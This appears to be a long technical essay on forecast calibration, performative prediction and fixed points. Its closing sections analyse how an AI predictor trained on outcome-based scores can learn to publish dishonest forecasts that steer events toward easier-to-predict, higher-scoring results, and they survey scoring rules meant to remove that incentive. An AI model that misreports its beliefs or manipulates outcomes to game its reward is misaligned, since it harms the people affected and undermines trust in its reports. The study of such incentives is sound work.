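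Let B(q) be the pair of average replies to forecast q. Because B is continuous, the program works for the same reason as Foster and Hart's setup, in which players share a public forecast. Errors near a corner p can cancel only if B(p) is close to p. On most days, a well-calibrated forecaster's forecast is therefore near a corner where this holds, and B(p) is an approximate Nash equilibrium at each such corner.

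More noise makes the replies steadier but also worse. Hazan and Kakade balance these effects by setting δ to the cube root of ε. With probability above 1/2, no player can then gain more than 4F + 22d·ε^(1/3) by switching, where F is the forecaster's calibration error. For ten actions, making the second term 0.1 requires a precision of about one in ten billion, which is demanding but still polynomial. The program can check its answer and start again if the run failed.

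The players are simulated by a few lines of code, and picking a best reply takes almost no time. So if finding equilibria is hard, the forecasting must be the hard part.

### Where forecasting stays fast

K29 can still be fast because it forecasts a single number, while the theorem allows the number of outcomes to grow. If each probability must be a multiple of one tenth, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. For any fixed number of outcomes, the count grows only polynomially with the precision, but no single polynomial bounds it for every number of outcomes and every precision.

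Using fewer tests also makes forecasts easier to compute. Perdomo and Recht consider yes-or-no events and a list of continuous features that may depend on the forecast and the circumstances of the case. The time to compute each forecast is nearly proportional to the length of the list. An agency that cares about ten groups of pupils needs only a short list, whereas weak calibration over many outcomes requires a test at every corner.

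An agency with twenty outcomes could also run K29 separately for each one. Each outcome's forecasts would be calibrated on their own, although the twenty numbers might not add up to 100%. Separate calibration isn't enough to find an equilibrium, because a player's reply depends on the whole list of forecasts. Two days with the same forecast for one action can therefore produce very different behaviour.

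Hazan and Kakade left open whether a forecaster can achieve sharp calibration efficiently. Their reduction does not settle the question, because the players in the program respond to the published forecast, whereas a randomized forecaster can guarantee sharp calibration only if its random draw stays hidden. With private draws, players approach correlated equilibria instead, which are easier to find. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that linear programming finds them in polynomial time for games written out as a full table of payoffs.

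### Does the evidence for hardness still hold?

The theorem shows that calibration is hard under the assumption that PPAD is hard, which nobody has proved. If P equals NP, every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow advised new readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

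A related assumption did fall that autumn. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with three terms per clause, takes time at least 2^(an) for n variables and some fixed a > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose running time Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give as

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

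This is faster than 2^(an) for every fixed a, but still far from polynomial. Hazan and Kakade did not use the hypothesis, so their theorem is unaffected.

Some sharper results about equilibria use a separate hypothesis for PPAD. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) states it as follows: End of the Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the length of the two programs that define the line. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by a factor of any power of log n. Translating End of the Line into 3SAT and running the new algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of slightly less than √(log n). The tilde allows this reduction, so the algorithm does not refute the hypothesis, though it would refute a version without the tilde.

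The difficulty of finding an approximate Nash equilibrium depends on the permitted error. According to *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), the problem is PPAD-complete when the error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. For a fixed error, an algorithm can solve it in quasi-polynomial time, roughly N^(log N) for N actions. Rubinstein (2016) showed in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, under the PPAD hypothesis, no algorithm is much faster for some fixed error. His result doesn't carry over directly to calibration, because Hazan and Kakade's reduction needs an error smaller than 1/d³, which shrinks as d grows.

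A forecaster might also accept a long list of numbers if most are nearly right. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns this kind of compromise in networks of simple arithmetic gates that feed back into one another. According to the conjecture, finding values for the gates remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may be wrong and the rest need only be approximately right. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of a strong form of the conjecture, but still states its own result as conditional on it.

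The newest evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. Earlier researchers had derived its hardness from strong assumptions, such as that certain lattice problems and repeated squaring are both hard. Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026), in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, needed no such assumption in a setting where everyone can query the same random function. They gave a fast way to generate PPAD problems that any solver limited to polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of solving. Real programs must replace the random function with an ordinary hash function, which does not always preserve hardness. Still, the evidence that PPAD is hard was stronger at the end of 2026 than when Hazan and Kakade wrote.

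### Retraining on the outcomes it causes

Companies rarely search for fixed points explicitly. They deploy a model, collect new data and retrain. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own deployment produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. (It need not be performatively optimal, since another model might do even better on the data that *it* would produce.)

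In 2020, Juan Perdomo and co-authors gave a condition under which retraining converges to a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the condition in terms of three numbers.

- The sensitivity σ limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one has to shift the points to turn one set into the other.
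- The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is the least rate at which the loss curves upward around its minimum.

Retraining converges from any starting point if σ < γ/β. To see why, suppose two models differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most σ, so the gradients of their losses differ by at most σβ. Because the loss is strongly convex, the two retrained models are then at most σβ/γ apart. This bound is below 1 when σ < γ/β, so each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most σβ/γ, and there can be only one stable model.

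Perdomo and co-authors also showed that convergence can fail if any of the three assumptions is missing. For example, a loss that is convex but not strongly convex can have a nearly flat bottom, so a tiny change in the data can move its minimum a long way.

For a single published probability p and squared error, β and γ are equal, and σ is the steepest slope of the response function R. Retraining replaces the last forecast p with R(p), the frequency that followed it. The condition is that R always changes more slowly than p.

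The two responses below both have a fixed point at 1/2 and start from a forecast of 60%. Values of 1.5 − 2p below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.

| Retraining | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.600 | 0.420 | 0.564 | 0.449 | 0.541 | 0.467 | 0.526 |
| R(p) = 1.5 − 2p, clipped | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the gentler response, each error is 0.8 times the previous one and on the other side of 1/2, so the forecasts converge. With the steeper response, each error is twice the previous one until the forecasts reach the ends of the interval, and then they alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The event then never happens after a forecast of 1 and always happens after a forecast of 0. This is worse than the contrary rule, under which a forecaster can keep the error near 1/2. Starting closer to 1/2 helps very little, since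 forecasts that start at 50.1% reach an end of the interval at the ninth retraining.

### Attracting and repelling fixed points

A fixed point is attracting if retraining converges to it from every forecast close enough to it, and repelling if retraining moves away from it even from very close by. The slope s of the response at the fixed point usually determines which, because each retraining multiplies a small error by about s. The fixed point is attracting if s is between −1 and 1, and repelling if s is below −1 or above 1. If s is exactly −1, as with R(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts can cycle without getting closer or farther away.

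The bank example has both attracting and repelling fixed points. Its response is flat around 5% and 95%, so those fixed points attract nearby forecasts. The slope at 50% is 1.5, so that fixed point repels them. Retraining from 48% leads to 5%, and retraining from 52% leads to 95%. An agency that only retrains would therefore almost never settle on 50%, although that forecast is as accurate as the other two.

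Moving the forecast only part of the way toward the new data can make some repelling fixed points attracting. With the response 1.5 − 2p, going a quarter of the way each time gives forecasts of 0.6, 0.525 and 0.506, which converge to 1/2. This works for steep negative slopes, where full retraining overshoots, but not for slopes above 1, where the new data lie beyond the old forecast, farther from the fixed point, so even a small step toward them moves the forecast away from it.

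Using the whole record is more reliable than reacting to the latest data. When the response to a forecast p is 1.5 − 2p, K29 with its earlier settings forecasts 1, then 0, then 1/2 on every later day. It settles this quickly because the response is symmetric. So when the forecast is a single number, a repelling fixed point is not hard to find, even though simple retraining fails to reach it.

When a forecast contains many numbers, the steepness of the response matters much more. If every retraining reduces the distance to the fixed point by a fifth, 21 rounds reduce it by 99%, whether the forecast contains one number or thousands. Hazan and Kakade's players can react far more steeply. In the example with ten actions, the bound allows their replies to change almost ten million times as fast as the forecast. Convergence theorems for retraining don't conflict with PPAD-hardness, because they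 exclude the responses that make the problem hard.

Later work on performative prediction, including Perdomo's 2025 reduction, randomized among several models instead of using one. This relaxed the limit on sensitivity and even allowed the response to jump. The choice of models still matters, because drawing at random from the alternating forecasts of 0 and 1 would be completely wrong every time.

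Continuity is also unnecessary if raising any forecast never lowers any outcome, as when fear about one bank spreads to others. Tarski's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a fixed point even if the response jumps. Suppose an agency publishes failure probabilities for d banks, starting at 0% for each, and rounds both its forecasts and the observed rates to whole percentages. Retraining never lowers a forecast, and each round raises at least one forecast by at least one percentage point until the agency reaches a fixed point, which takes at most 100d rounds.

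This count grows with the number of grid steps, and that number is enormous if the forecasts have many digits. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) shows that if any of several standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no algorithm can always find a fixed point on such fine grids in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. For forecasts in whole percentages, simple retraining from zero is fast enough.

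## What passing a calibration test shows

A forecaster who uses K29, or who randomizes between neighbouring probabilities, can pass a calibration test however the weather turns out and without knowing any meteorology. Some theorists therefore fault the tests, because passing one can't show that a forecaster is an expert. Others answer that calibrated forecasts are valuable to the people who act on them, whatever the forecaster knows.

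### Repeating yesterday's weather

A forecaster can match the overall frequency of rain by saying 0 on the first day and then repeating the previous day's weather. Suppose a week goes wet, wet, dry, wet, dry, dry, wet. The forecasts are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and only two of the seven are right. The average forecast is 3/7 and the frequency of rain is 4/7.

Each wet day adds 1 to the total of the outcomes that day and 1 to the total of the forecasts the next day, so the two totals can differ only by the last day's outcome. After T days, the average forecast is therefore within 1/T of the average outcome. No rule can guarantee a gap smaller than 1/(2T), because the last outcome always comes after the last forecast.

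Perdomo and Recht call this kind of forecasting "bookkeeping." They separate the calculation, which anybody can do, from the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The 1/T guarantee depends only on the calculation. In their view, a forecast is good or bad relative to a stated evaluation, and whoever states the evaluation largely determines the forecasts.

A tester can use a stricter test. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet forever. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days taken separately. Yet it always rains after two dry days, so the forecaster fails a test that checks those days on their own. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomized forecaster can pass even a test that combines every checking rule a computer program can apply to the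 past record. But passing guarantees only that the forecasts will eventually match the past, which may be little help in predicting the days to come.

### The sceptics' theorems

In the same year, Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. His theorem covers any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on n days of forecasts and outcomes, provided that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε. For every such test, there is a randomized forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

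Suppose n = 1 and ε = 5%. If the true chance of rain is 50%, an honest expert says 50%, and a test that fails this forecast on either a wet day or a dry day would fail the expert at least half the time. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 50%. With 100 days, always saying 50% no longer works, because the test can fail a forecaster who does so if fewer than 40 or more than 60 days are wet. If a fair coin decided each day's weather, an honest expert would fail this test only about 3.5% of the time. The ignorant forecaster now needs a more sophisticated strategy, and the theorem guarantees that one exists.

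The proof has the same form as Hart's minimax proof of calibration. A forecaster who knew the adversary's distribution over weather sequences could report the true probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. A minimax theorem by Ky Fan then implies that a single randomized forecaster can do as well against every sequence. Choosing at random among several distributions doesn't help the adversary, because the result is just another distribution whose probabilities the forecaster could report.

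Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, dropped the fixed number of days, so their tester can watch forever and reject the forecaster at any time. They require the test to be future-independent, meaning that a rejection today depends only on the weather and forecasts so far. If such a test rejects a forecaster who announces the true probabilities with probability at most ε, then for any δ > 0, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can randomize the forecasts to keep the chance of rejection below ε + δ on every sequence.

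Continuity matters here too, because Fan's theorem needs a compact set of strategies and a payoff that, as the strategy changes, jumps only in the direction the theorem allows. Olszewski and Sandroni make the set of strategies compact by having the forecaster choose from a finite list of numbers each day. Future-independence ensures that the payoff meets its condition, because a rejection depends on finitely many forecasts and changing later ones cannot undo it. The lists must also be fine enough that an informed forecaster who rounds the true probabilities still passes almost as often.

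They restate the theorem as a hiring problem. Suppose the tester pays for forecasts in advance and fines the forecaster $100 if they fail the test. An honest expert with a 5% chance of failing would need a fee of at least $5. But at any fee above $5, an ignorant forecaster can also afford to accept, even when judging the contract by its worst case. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the fee has to rise with it.

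### Tests that resist an ignorant forecaster

The tester has to ask the forecaster for more to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One option is to demand the forecaster's whole theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. For 30 days, that means 2³⁰ − 1 forecasts, or about a billion, nearly all for histories that will never occur. The test can then use predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after" before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow.

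Dekel and Feinberg built tests of this kind in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (working paper 2005, published 2006). Each test assigns every theory a set of infinite weather sequences that has probability 1 if the theory is true but is meagre, the topological sense of "small" that Belot used. The theory passes only if the actual sequence is in its set. For a fair coin, for example, the sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 form a meagre set with probability 1. Whatever theory the forecaster announces, all but a meagre set of sequences refute it, and it would fail with probability 1 under all but a meagre set of rival distributions.

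That defeats a forecaster who announces one theory, but one who draws a theory at random might still pass on every sequence. Dekel and Feinberg showed that the sets can be chosen so that every forecaster who randomizes is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test without this assumption.

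If the tester accepts a small chance of rejecting a true theory, a false theory can fail these tests after finitely many days, but no theory can pass them in finite time. Foster and Vohra add that an ignorant forecaster can take extremely long to fail. The guarantee is only that each ignorant forecaster fails on some sequences of weather, and the actual weather may not be one of them.

Whether a forecaster can meet the demand for a full theory depends on where the forecasts come from. A program that uses only past weather is already a full theory, and its owner can hand over the code. A meteorologist who studies new satellite images every evening has no such theory to give, so the tester must go back to judging one forecast at a time.

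The tester can also use prior knowledge about the weather. Suppose the tester knows that the true chance of rain is always at most 10% or at least 90%. The tester can immediately fail anyone who forecasts a chance between those values, then count the days on which the outcome given the lower probability happened and fail anyone with more than 30 such days in 100. An expert practically never fails. But if a fair coin determines the weather, that outcome will happen on about half the days, and any forecaster, randomized or not, will fail with probability above 99.99%. So for every ignorant forecaster, there is some sequence on which they fail with probability above 99.99%. The minimax argument doesn't apply because mixtures of the permitted distributions include the fair coin, and the forecaster may not announce its 50% chance of rain.

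Few testers have such convenient knowledge. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) uses a more natural restriction, to processes that a forecaster can learn from data well enough to predict distant frequencies. The expert has to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. An informed expert can meet the deadline, and an uninformed one cannot manipulate the test.

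Keeping the test secret helps the tester to some extent, because the theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the probabilities with which the tester will choose among several. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single randomized strategy can reliably pass every future-independent test. Limits on computing power can also help the tester. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, and nobody has published a fast algorithm for doing that on ordinary computers.

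In practice the tester can often compare two forecasters, which is much easier than judging one. Suppose wet and dry days alternate for 20 days. A forecaster who knows the pattern gives the whole sequence probability 1, while one who always says 50% gives it less than one in a million. According to Foster and Vohra, such a comparison can pick out the informed forecaster within a fixed time if one of the two is informed. If neither is, both may pass, even when they work independently. A proper scoring rule can likewise rank two forecasters, but a middling score may come from ignorance or from weather that nobody could have predicted better.

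### What a user gains

The defenders accept these theorems. Foster and Hart say "forecasting" is the wrong word for what a calibrated procedure does and suggest "backcasting," because each forecast is chosen to improve the past record. They also use the point to explain the good calibration of election sites and of the amateur "superforecasters" in Philip Tetlock's tournaments. They argue, as a sceptic could, that calibration is so easy for yes-or-no events that we shouldn't be surprised to find it often.

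They value calibration because it lets one person forecast and another decide, as with the traveler in a new city. They also give the example of a model that predicts which customers will go bankrupt. If its forecasts are calibrated, a lender can set a cutoff directly from the costs and benefits of a loan.

Suppose it rained on exactly a fraction c of the days with forecast c. Then the best action when the chance of rain is c is also the best single action for those days. So a user who trusts the forecasts does at least as well as one who reinterprets them by any fixed rule. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) lists this guarantee under the name "no regrets," and it holds for every user, however she values the outcomes. The argument uses only the record of forecasts and outcomes, so it holds whether or not the forecaster knew anything.

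A forecaster can pass a calibration test without giving useful forecasts. Forecaster B, who said 50% every day while wet and dry days alternated, had a perfect score, but someone using those forecasts would make the wrong choice about her umbrella half the time. Calibration protects her from misreading a forecast, but she still needs an expert to get an informative one. I think this settles most of the dispute, because the sceptics are asking whom to hire, while the defenders are asking whether to take the numbers at face value.

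### An exact threshold at 70%

The no-regret argument relies on sharp calibration. A forecaster whose forecasts are known before the outcome is chosen can guarantee only continuous calibration, which lets errors at nearby forecasts cancel.

Suppose that a user's loss is 1 if she gets wet and 0.7 if she carries an umbrella, so she carries one when the forecast is 70% or more. On 100 days the forecast is 69.9%, and it rains on all of them. On another 100 days the forecast is 70.1%, and it rains on 40, so it rains on 70% of the days overall. The sharp score is 0.301, but the smooth score is about 0.003 with a tent that reaches ten percentage points. The table gives the average loss per day for four ways of using these forecasts.

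| Rule | Days at 69.9% | Days at 70.1% | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella at 70% or more | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Umbrella every day | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance of taking the umbrella rises from 0 at 65% to 1 at 75% | 0.853 | 0.553 | 0.703 |
| Umbrella only below 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A user who trusts the forecasts exactly would expect to pay about 0.70 a day. She pays 0.85, which is worse than ignoring them.

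Foster and Hart reply that a user this close to her threshold is nearly indifferent and can randomize. The claim that she is nearly indifferent is wrong for the user in the example. It would be right if the chance of rain really were 70.1%, but it rained on 40% of those days, and carrying the umbrella left her 0.3 a day worse off than leaving it at home.

The second half is right. When she randomizes, her cost falls to 0.703, almost what it would be if the forecast had been a calibrated 70% every day. If the forecasts are correct, her gradual rule adds at most 0.00625 a day to her cost compared with the exact threshold, and the largest increase comes at forecasts of 67.5% and 72.5%. She still does much worse than somebody who noticed the pattern and reversed the advice, whose cost would be 0.55, because randomizing throws away the information in the tiny differences between forecasts.

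### Bounds for every decision

Recent work extends this example to all decisions. Adding uniform noise of up to five percentage points to the forecast and then applying the 70% threshold produces exactly the gradual rule in the table. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, consider noise of up to σ and a smooth calibration error of e per day. For any user with bounded payoffs, the gain from reinterpreting the noisy forecasts is at most of order

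σ + e/σ.

The first term is the loss from acting on a forecast that is off by up to σ. The second reflects how well the noise masks small differences, since it makes two forecasts much closer together than σ nearly indistinguishable. The best choice is σ = √e, which makes the whole bound of order √e. If e = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, ignoring constants.

The user's decisions have to be compared with reinterpretations of the *noisy* forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the forecast is always just on the wrong side of 50%, so a user who trusts it is wrong every day. Noise makes her right half the time, but reinterpreting the original forecasts would have made her right every time. No bound that shrinks with e can hold for a comparison with the original forecasts.

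Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, had proved a related bound of order √ε for forecasts at distance ε from calibration. They also showed that no method of adjusting the forecasts without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a better order. So users get a weaker guarantee from a forecaster who aims for smooth calibration and leaves them to add noise than from one who aims to protect them directly.

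Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure that protection with the calibration decision loss, or CDL. It is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain per day if someone replaced each forecast with the frequency that went with it. If K is the sharp score, then

K² ≤ CDL ≤ 2K.

A low sharp score therefore protects every user, but requiring one can be stricter than necessary. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40% and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%. The sharp score is 0.2, yet a user with a threshold of 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the correct side of that threshold. Other users lose something, but the same error often affects only some of them. Hu and Wu's randomized forecaster uses this to reduce the CDL faster than any forecaster can reduce the sharp score.

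| What the forecaster keeps low | Guaranteed loss per day to a user, after T days | Works if the forecast leaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp score | At most 2K, where the best possible K is between order T^−0.456 and T^−0.337 | No |
| CDL | Order (log T)/√T | No |
| Smooth calibration error | Order T^−1/4, if the user adds noise | Yes, if the noise stays private |

When Hartline and colleagues wrote, it was still possible that the last rate could be improved to T^−1/3, because nobody knew how small the distance to calibration could be. Ji and Gu's lower bound of November 2026 rules out that improvement for this method.

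The last column matters most for public forecasts. Under the contrary rule, a user with a threshold of 50% carries an umbrella on every dry day and on no wet day. Her loss is the largest possible, and no forecaster can prevent it. Although a public forecaster must give up hidden randomness, the user can still prevent this loss by tossing a coin when the forecast is close to 50%, as long as whoever controls the outcome doesn't see the coin.

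### When the test penalizes an honest expert

Ranking forecasters by smooth calibration error may favor a strategist over an expert. Suppose they forecast a million tosses of a fair coin. An honest expert says 50% every time and typically ends with a total error of about 400. Qiao and Zheng's strategic forecaster shades each forecast to offset earlier errors, and its total error grows far more slowly. It has no information that the expert lacks, and each shaded forecast is slightly less accurate than the expert's.

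*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) starts from two ordinary requirements for a measure, that accurate forecasts receive a small penalty and inaccurate ones a large penalty. A measure can meet both and still reward an expert for misreporting their beliefs, so truthfulness is a separate requirement. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) credits Qiao and Zhao with a measure, subsampled step calibration, that has a truthfulness property and also bears on users' decisions.

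## Which fixed point an AI predictor reaches

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that, as John McCarthy stated in 1956, this works only if neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. A forecaster who can influence it can improve the score by predicting the event better or by making it easier to predict. A forecast can therefore come true, or score well, and still be bad for the people it concerns.

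### Stable and optimal predictors

A performatively stable predictor has the lowest loss on the outcomes it brought about, while a performatively optimal one has the lowest loss when we judge each predictor on the outcomes it would bring about.

A predictor can pass continuous tests and still have a much higher squared error than necessary. On Perdomo's jump map, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A predictor that randomly chooses between 50% and 50.1% passes continuous tests on this map, but its squared error is about 0.25. A predictor that always forecasts 0 has a squared error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1% of the time.

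| Forecast | Frequency of the event | Squared error | Best single forecast for the same outcomes | Its squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50.1%, at random | 50.05% | 0.25 | 50.05% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.0099 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.0100 | 99% | 0.0099 |

The random predictor is stable, up to a rounding error, because no other forecast would have done better on its outcomes. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal but not stable. For example, someone who looks at the outcomes after a forecast of 0% will conclude that 1% would have been slightly better.

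Acting on that conclusion is a mistake. If an agency starts with a forecast of 0% and retrains, its next forecast is 1%, and the event then happens 2% of the time. The forecast rises by one point per round until it reaches 50%, then alternates between 51% and 50%. Each step up to 50% would have reduced the error on the outcomes already collected by 0.0001, but the error on new outcomes grows from 0.01 to 0.25.

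Perdomo proves that calibration generally leads to stability. If a predictor of a yes-or-no event passes the tests p − 1/2 and h(x) − 1/2 to within ε, for every alternative predictor h in a set, then no alternative in the set beats its squared error by more than 2ε on the outcomes its own forecasts produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data they produce never count against them.

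They also divide a predictor's performance into learning, which means fitting the existing outcomes, and steering, which means changing them. Suppose the agency uses the random predictor and considers switching to a forecast of 0. On the existing outcomes, that forecast has an error of 0.50, twice the random predictor's, because the event happens half the time. Publishing it changes the outcomes and lowers its error by 0.49, so its advantage over the random predictor comes entirely from steering. If the event is a bank failure, a forecast of 0 saves nearly every bank, while a forecast of 1 has the same error but ruins nearly every bank.

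### Why the best score may require a false forecast

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster who chooses the forecast with the highest expected score. The forecaster knows how the world responds to forecasts, but the client doesn't. The paper calls a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after taking its publication into account.

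Squared error shows why an honest forecast is usually not the best one. If publishing p gives the event probability R(p), the expected squared error is

R(p)(1 − R(p)) + (p − R(p))².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability. At a fixed point the second term is zero. Moving the forecast a small amount h away from the fixed point increases the second term by an amount of order h², but changes the first by an amount of order h. So a small move in the right direction reduces the total, unless the response is flat at the fixed point or the fixed point is 1/2.

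For example, let R(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p. The only fixed point is 70%, with an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 80% has the lowest expected error, 0.205, even though it makes the event happen 72.5% of the time and is therefore 7.5 points too high. Its expected error is lower than at the fixed point because the event has become easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which any misreport lowers the expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the event. For a yes-or-no event, their argument starts with the response R(p) = p, under which every forecast is correct. These forecasts still differ in expected score. Under squared error, for instance, the expected error is 0 for a forecast of 0 and 0.25 for a forecast of 1/2. A slight tilt in the response can leave only one fixed point, at a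 forecast with a poor score. The tilt hardly changes the scores, so some other forecast still scores better than the fixed point.

The best forecast can even be far from the only fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues plot an example in which the event's probability rises from 2.4% at a forecast of 0 to 80% at a forecast of 80%, and stays at 80% for higher forecasts. The fixed point is 80%, where the expected squared error is 0.16. A forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of 0.024, because the event then has only a 2.4% chance of happening.

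### How far the forecast can be from the truth

The error is small if the world responds weakly. Let L be the steepest slope of R. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

|p − R(p)| ≤ L · |p − 1/2|.

In the example with a fixed point of 70%, the bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is exactly the error. Since p is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, the error is at most L/2. If raising a forecast by ten points moves the event by at most one point, the forecaster never gains by misreporting by more than five points. This bound is a second reason to prefer gradual responses to forecasts, besides the existence of a fixed point. However, the bound doesn't keep the forecast near the fixed point if L is close to 1.

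Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five outcomes, using randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point. The responses are toy examples, so we can't infer from these distances how large the error would be for a real forecaster.

A different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like for a yes-or-no event. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p. The error is at most L times the ratio of G's slope to its curvature, because the slope measures how much the forecaster gains by steering the probability and the curvature measures how much it loses by misreporting. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With L = 0.25 and K = 25, the forecast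 is always within one percentage point of the true probability.

The drawback is that the penalties for misreporting become very uneven. With K = 25, a misreport of a given size is penalized about 270,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A model trained with such a rule might be accurate only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which is proportional to L when L is small.

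### Training that treats outcomes as given

The slope of the expected squared error with respect to the forecast is

2(p − R(p)) + (1 − 2p) · R′(p).

The first part is zero only at fixed points. The second part, which contains the slope R′ of the response, measures what the forecaster gains or loses by changing the event. Training on outcomes already collected uses only the first part, because a new forecast can't change old data. In the example above, a model that starts at 80% and retrains on each round of outcomes forecasts 72.5%, then 70.6%, then 70.2%, approaching the fixed point at 70%.

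This kind of training leads to a fixed point if the response to the forecasts is gradual enough for retraining to converge. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it could be safer than maximizing the score, because the forecasts are honest and accidents such as the starting point determine which fixed point they reach. They find similar results for prediction markets, where equilibrium forecasts are close to fixed points if each trader has little weight.

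Reinforcement learning can behave differently, because the model tries various forecasts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the forecasts are public before the event, their scores include their effect on the outcome, so training can strengthen forecasts that steer the outcome toward a high score. The same happens if a company runs several predictors and keeps the one with the best live record. On the jump map, the company would keep a predictor that always forecasts 0 or always forecasts 1.

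Developers already train language models to forecast events by rewarding them based on outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this improved squared-error scores by 5–10% in earlier work, but that long training can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. Although this resembles steering on the jump map, a model can't steer outcomes if the training questions are about past events. The paper treats extreme forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests remedies such as ending training earlier.

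A developer can also change the reward so that the predictor gains nothing by steering. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds audits to the model and constructs scoring rules that discourage manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses zero-sum competition, in which each of two predictors receives its own score minus its rival's, so neither gains by making the event easier for both to predict. In a toy environment that rewarded steering, models trained this way did not learn to steer. The method also removed steering from models that had already learned it, and it worked faster than taking away the reward for steering.

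### Choosing a fixed point on purpose

If there are several fixed points, rewarding accuracy may not lead the forecaster to the one people want. For the bank from earlier, the correct forecasts of 5% and 95% both have an expected squared error of 0.0475. The exponential rule gives the higher probability a better expected score. The forecaster would therefore choose 95% whether it is asked if the bank will fail or if it will survive, so the wording of the question would determine which outcome becomes likely.

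Fixed-point decision theory makes the choice of fixed point explicit. Demski describes it in *FixDT* and credits Scott Garrabrant with the name. The agent starts with a function that maps each set of probabilities it might adopt to what would happen if it adopted them. The agent must then satisfy two constraints.

- The epistemic constraint is that the agent adopts a fixed point of this function, so that its probabilities do not refute themselves.
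- The instrumental constraint is that, among the fixed points, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

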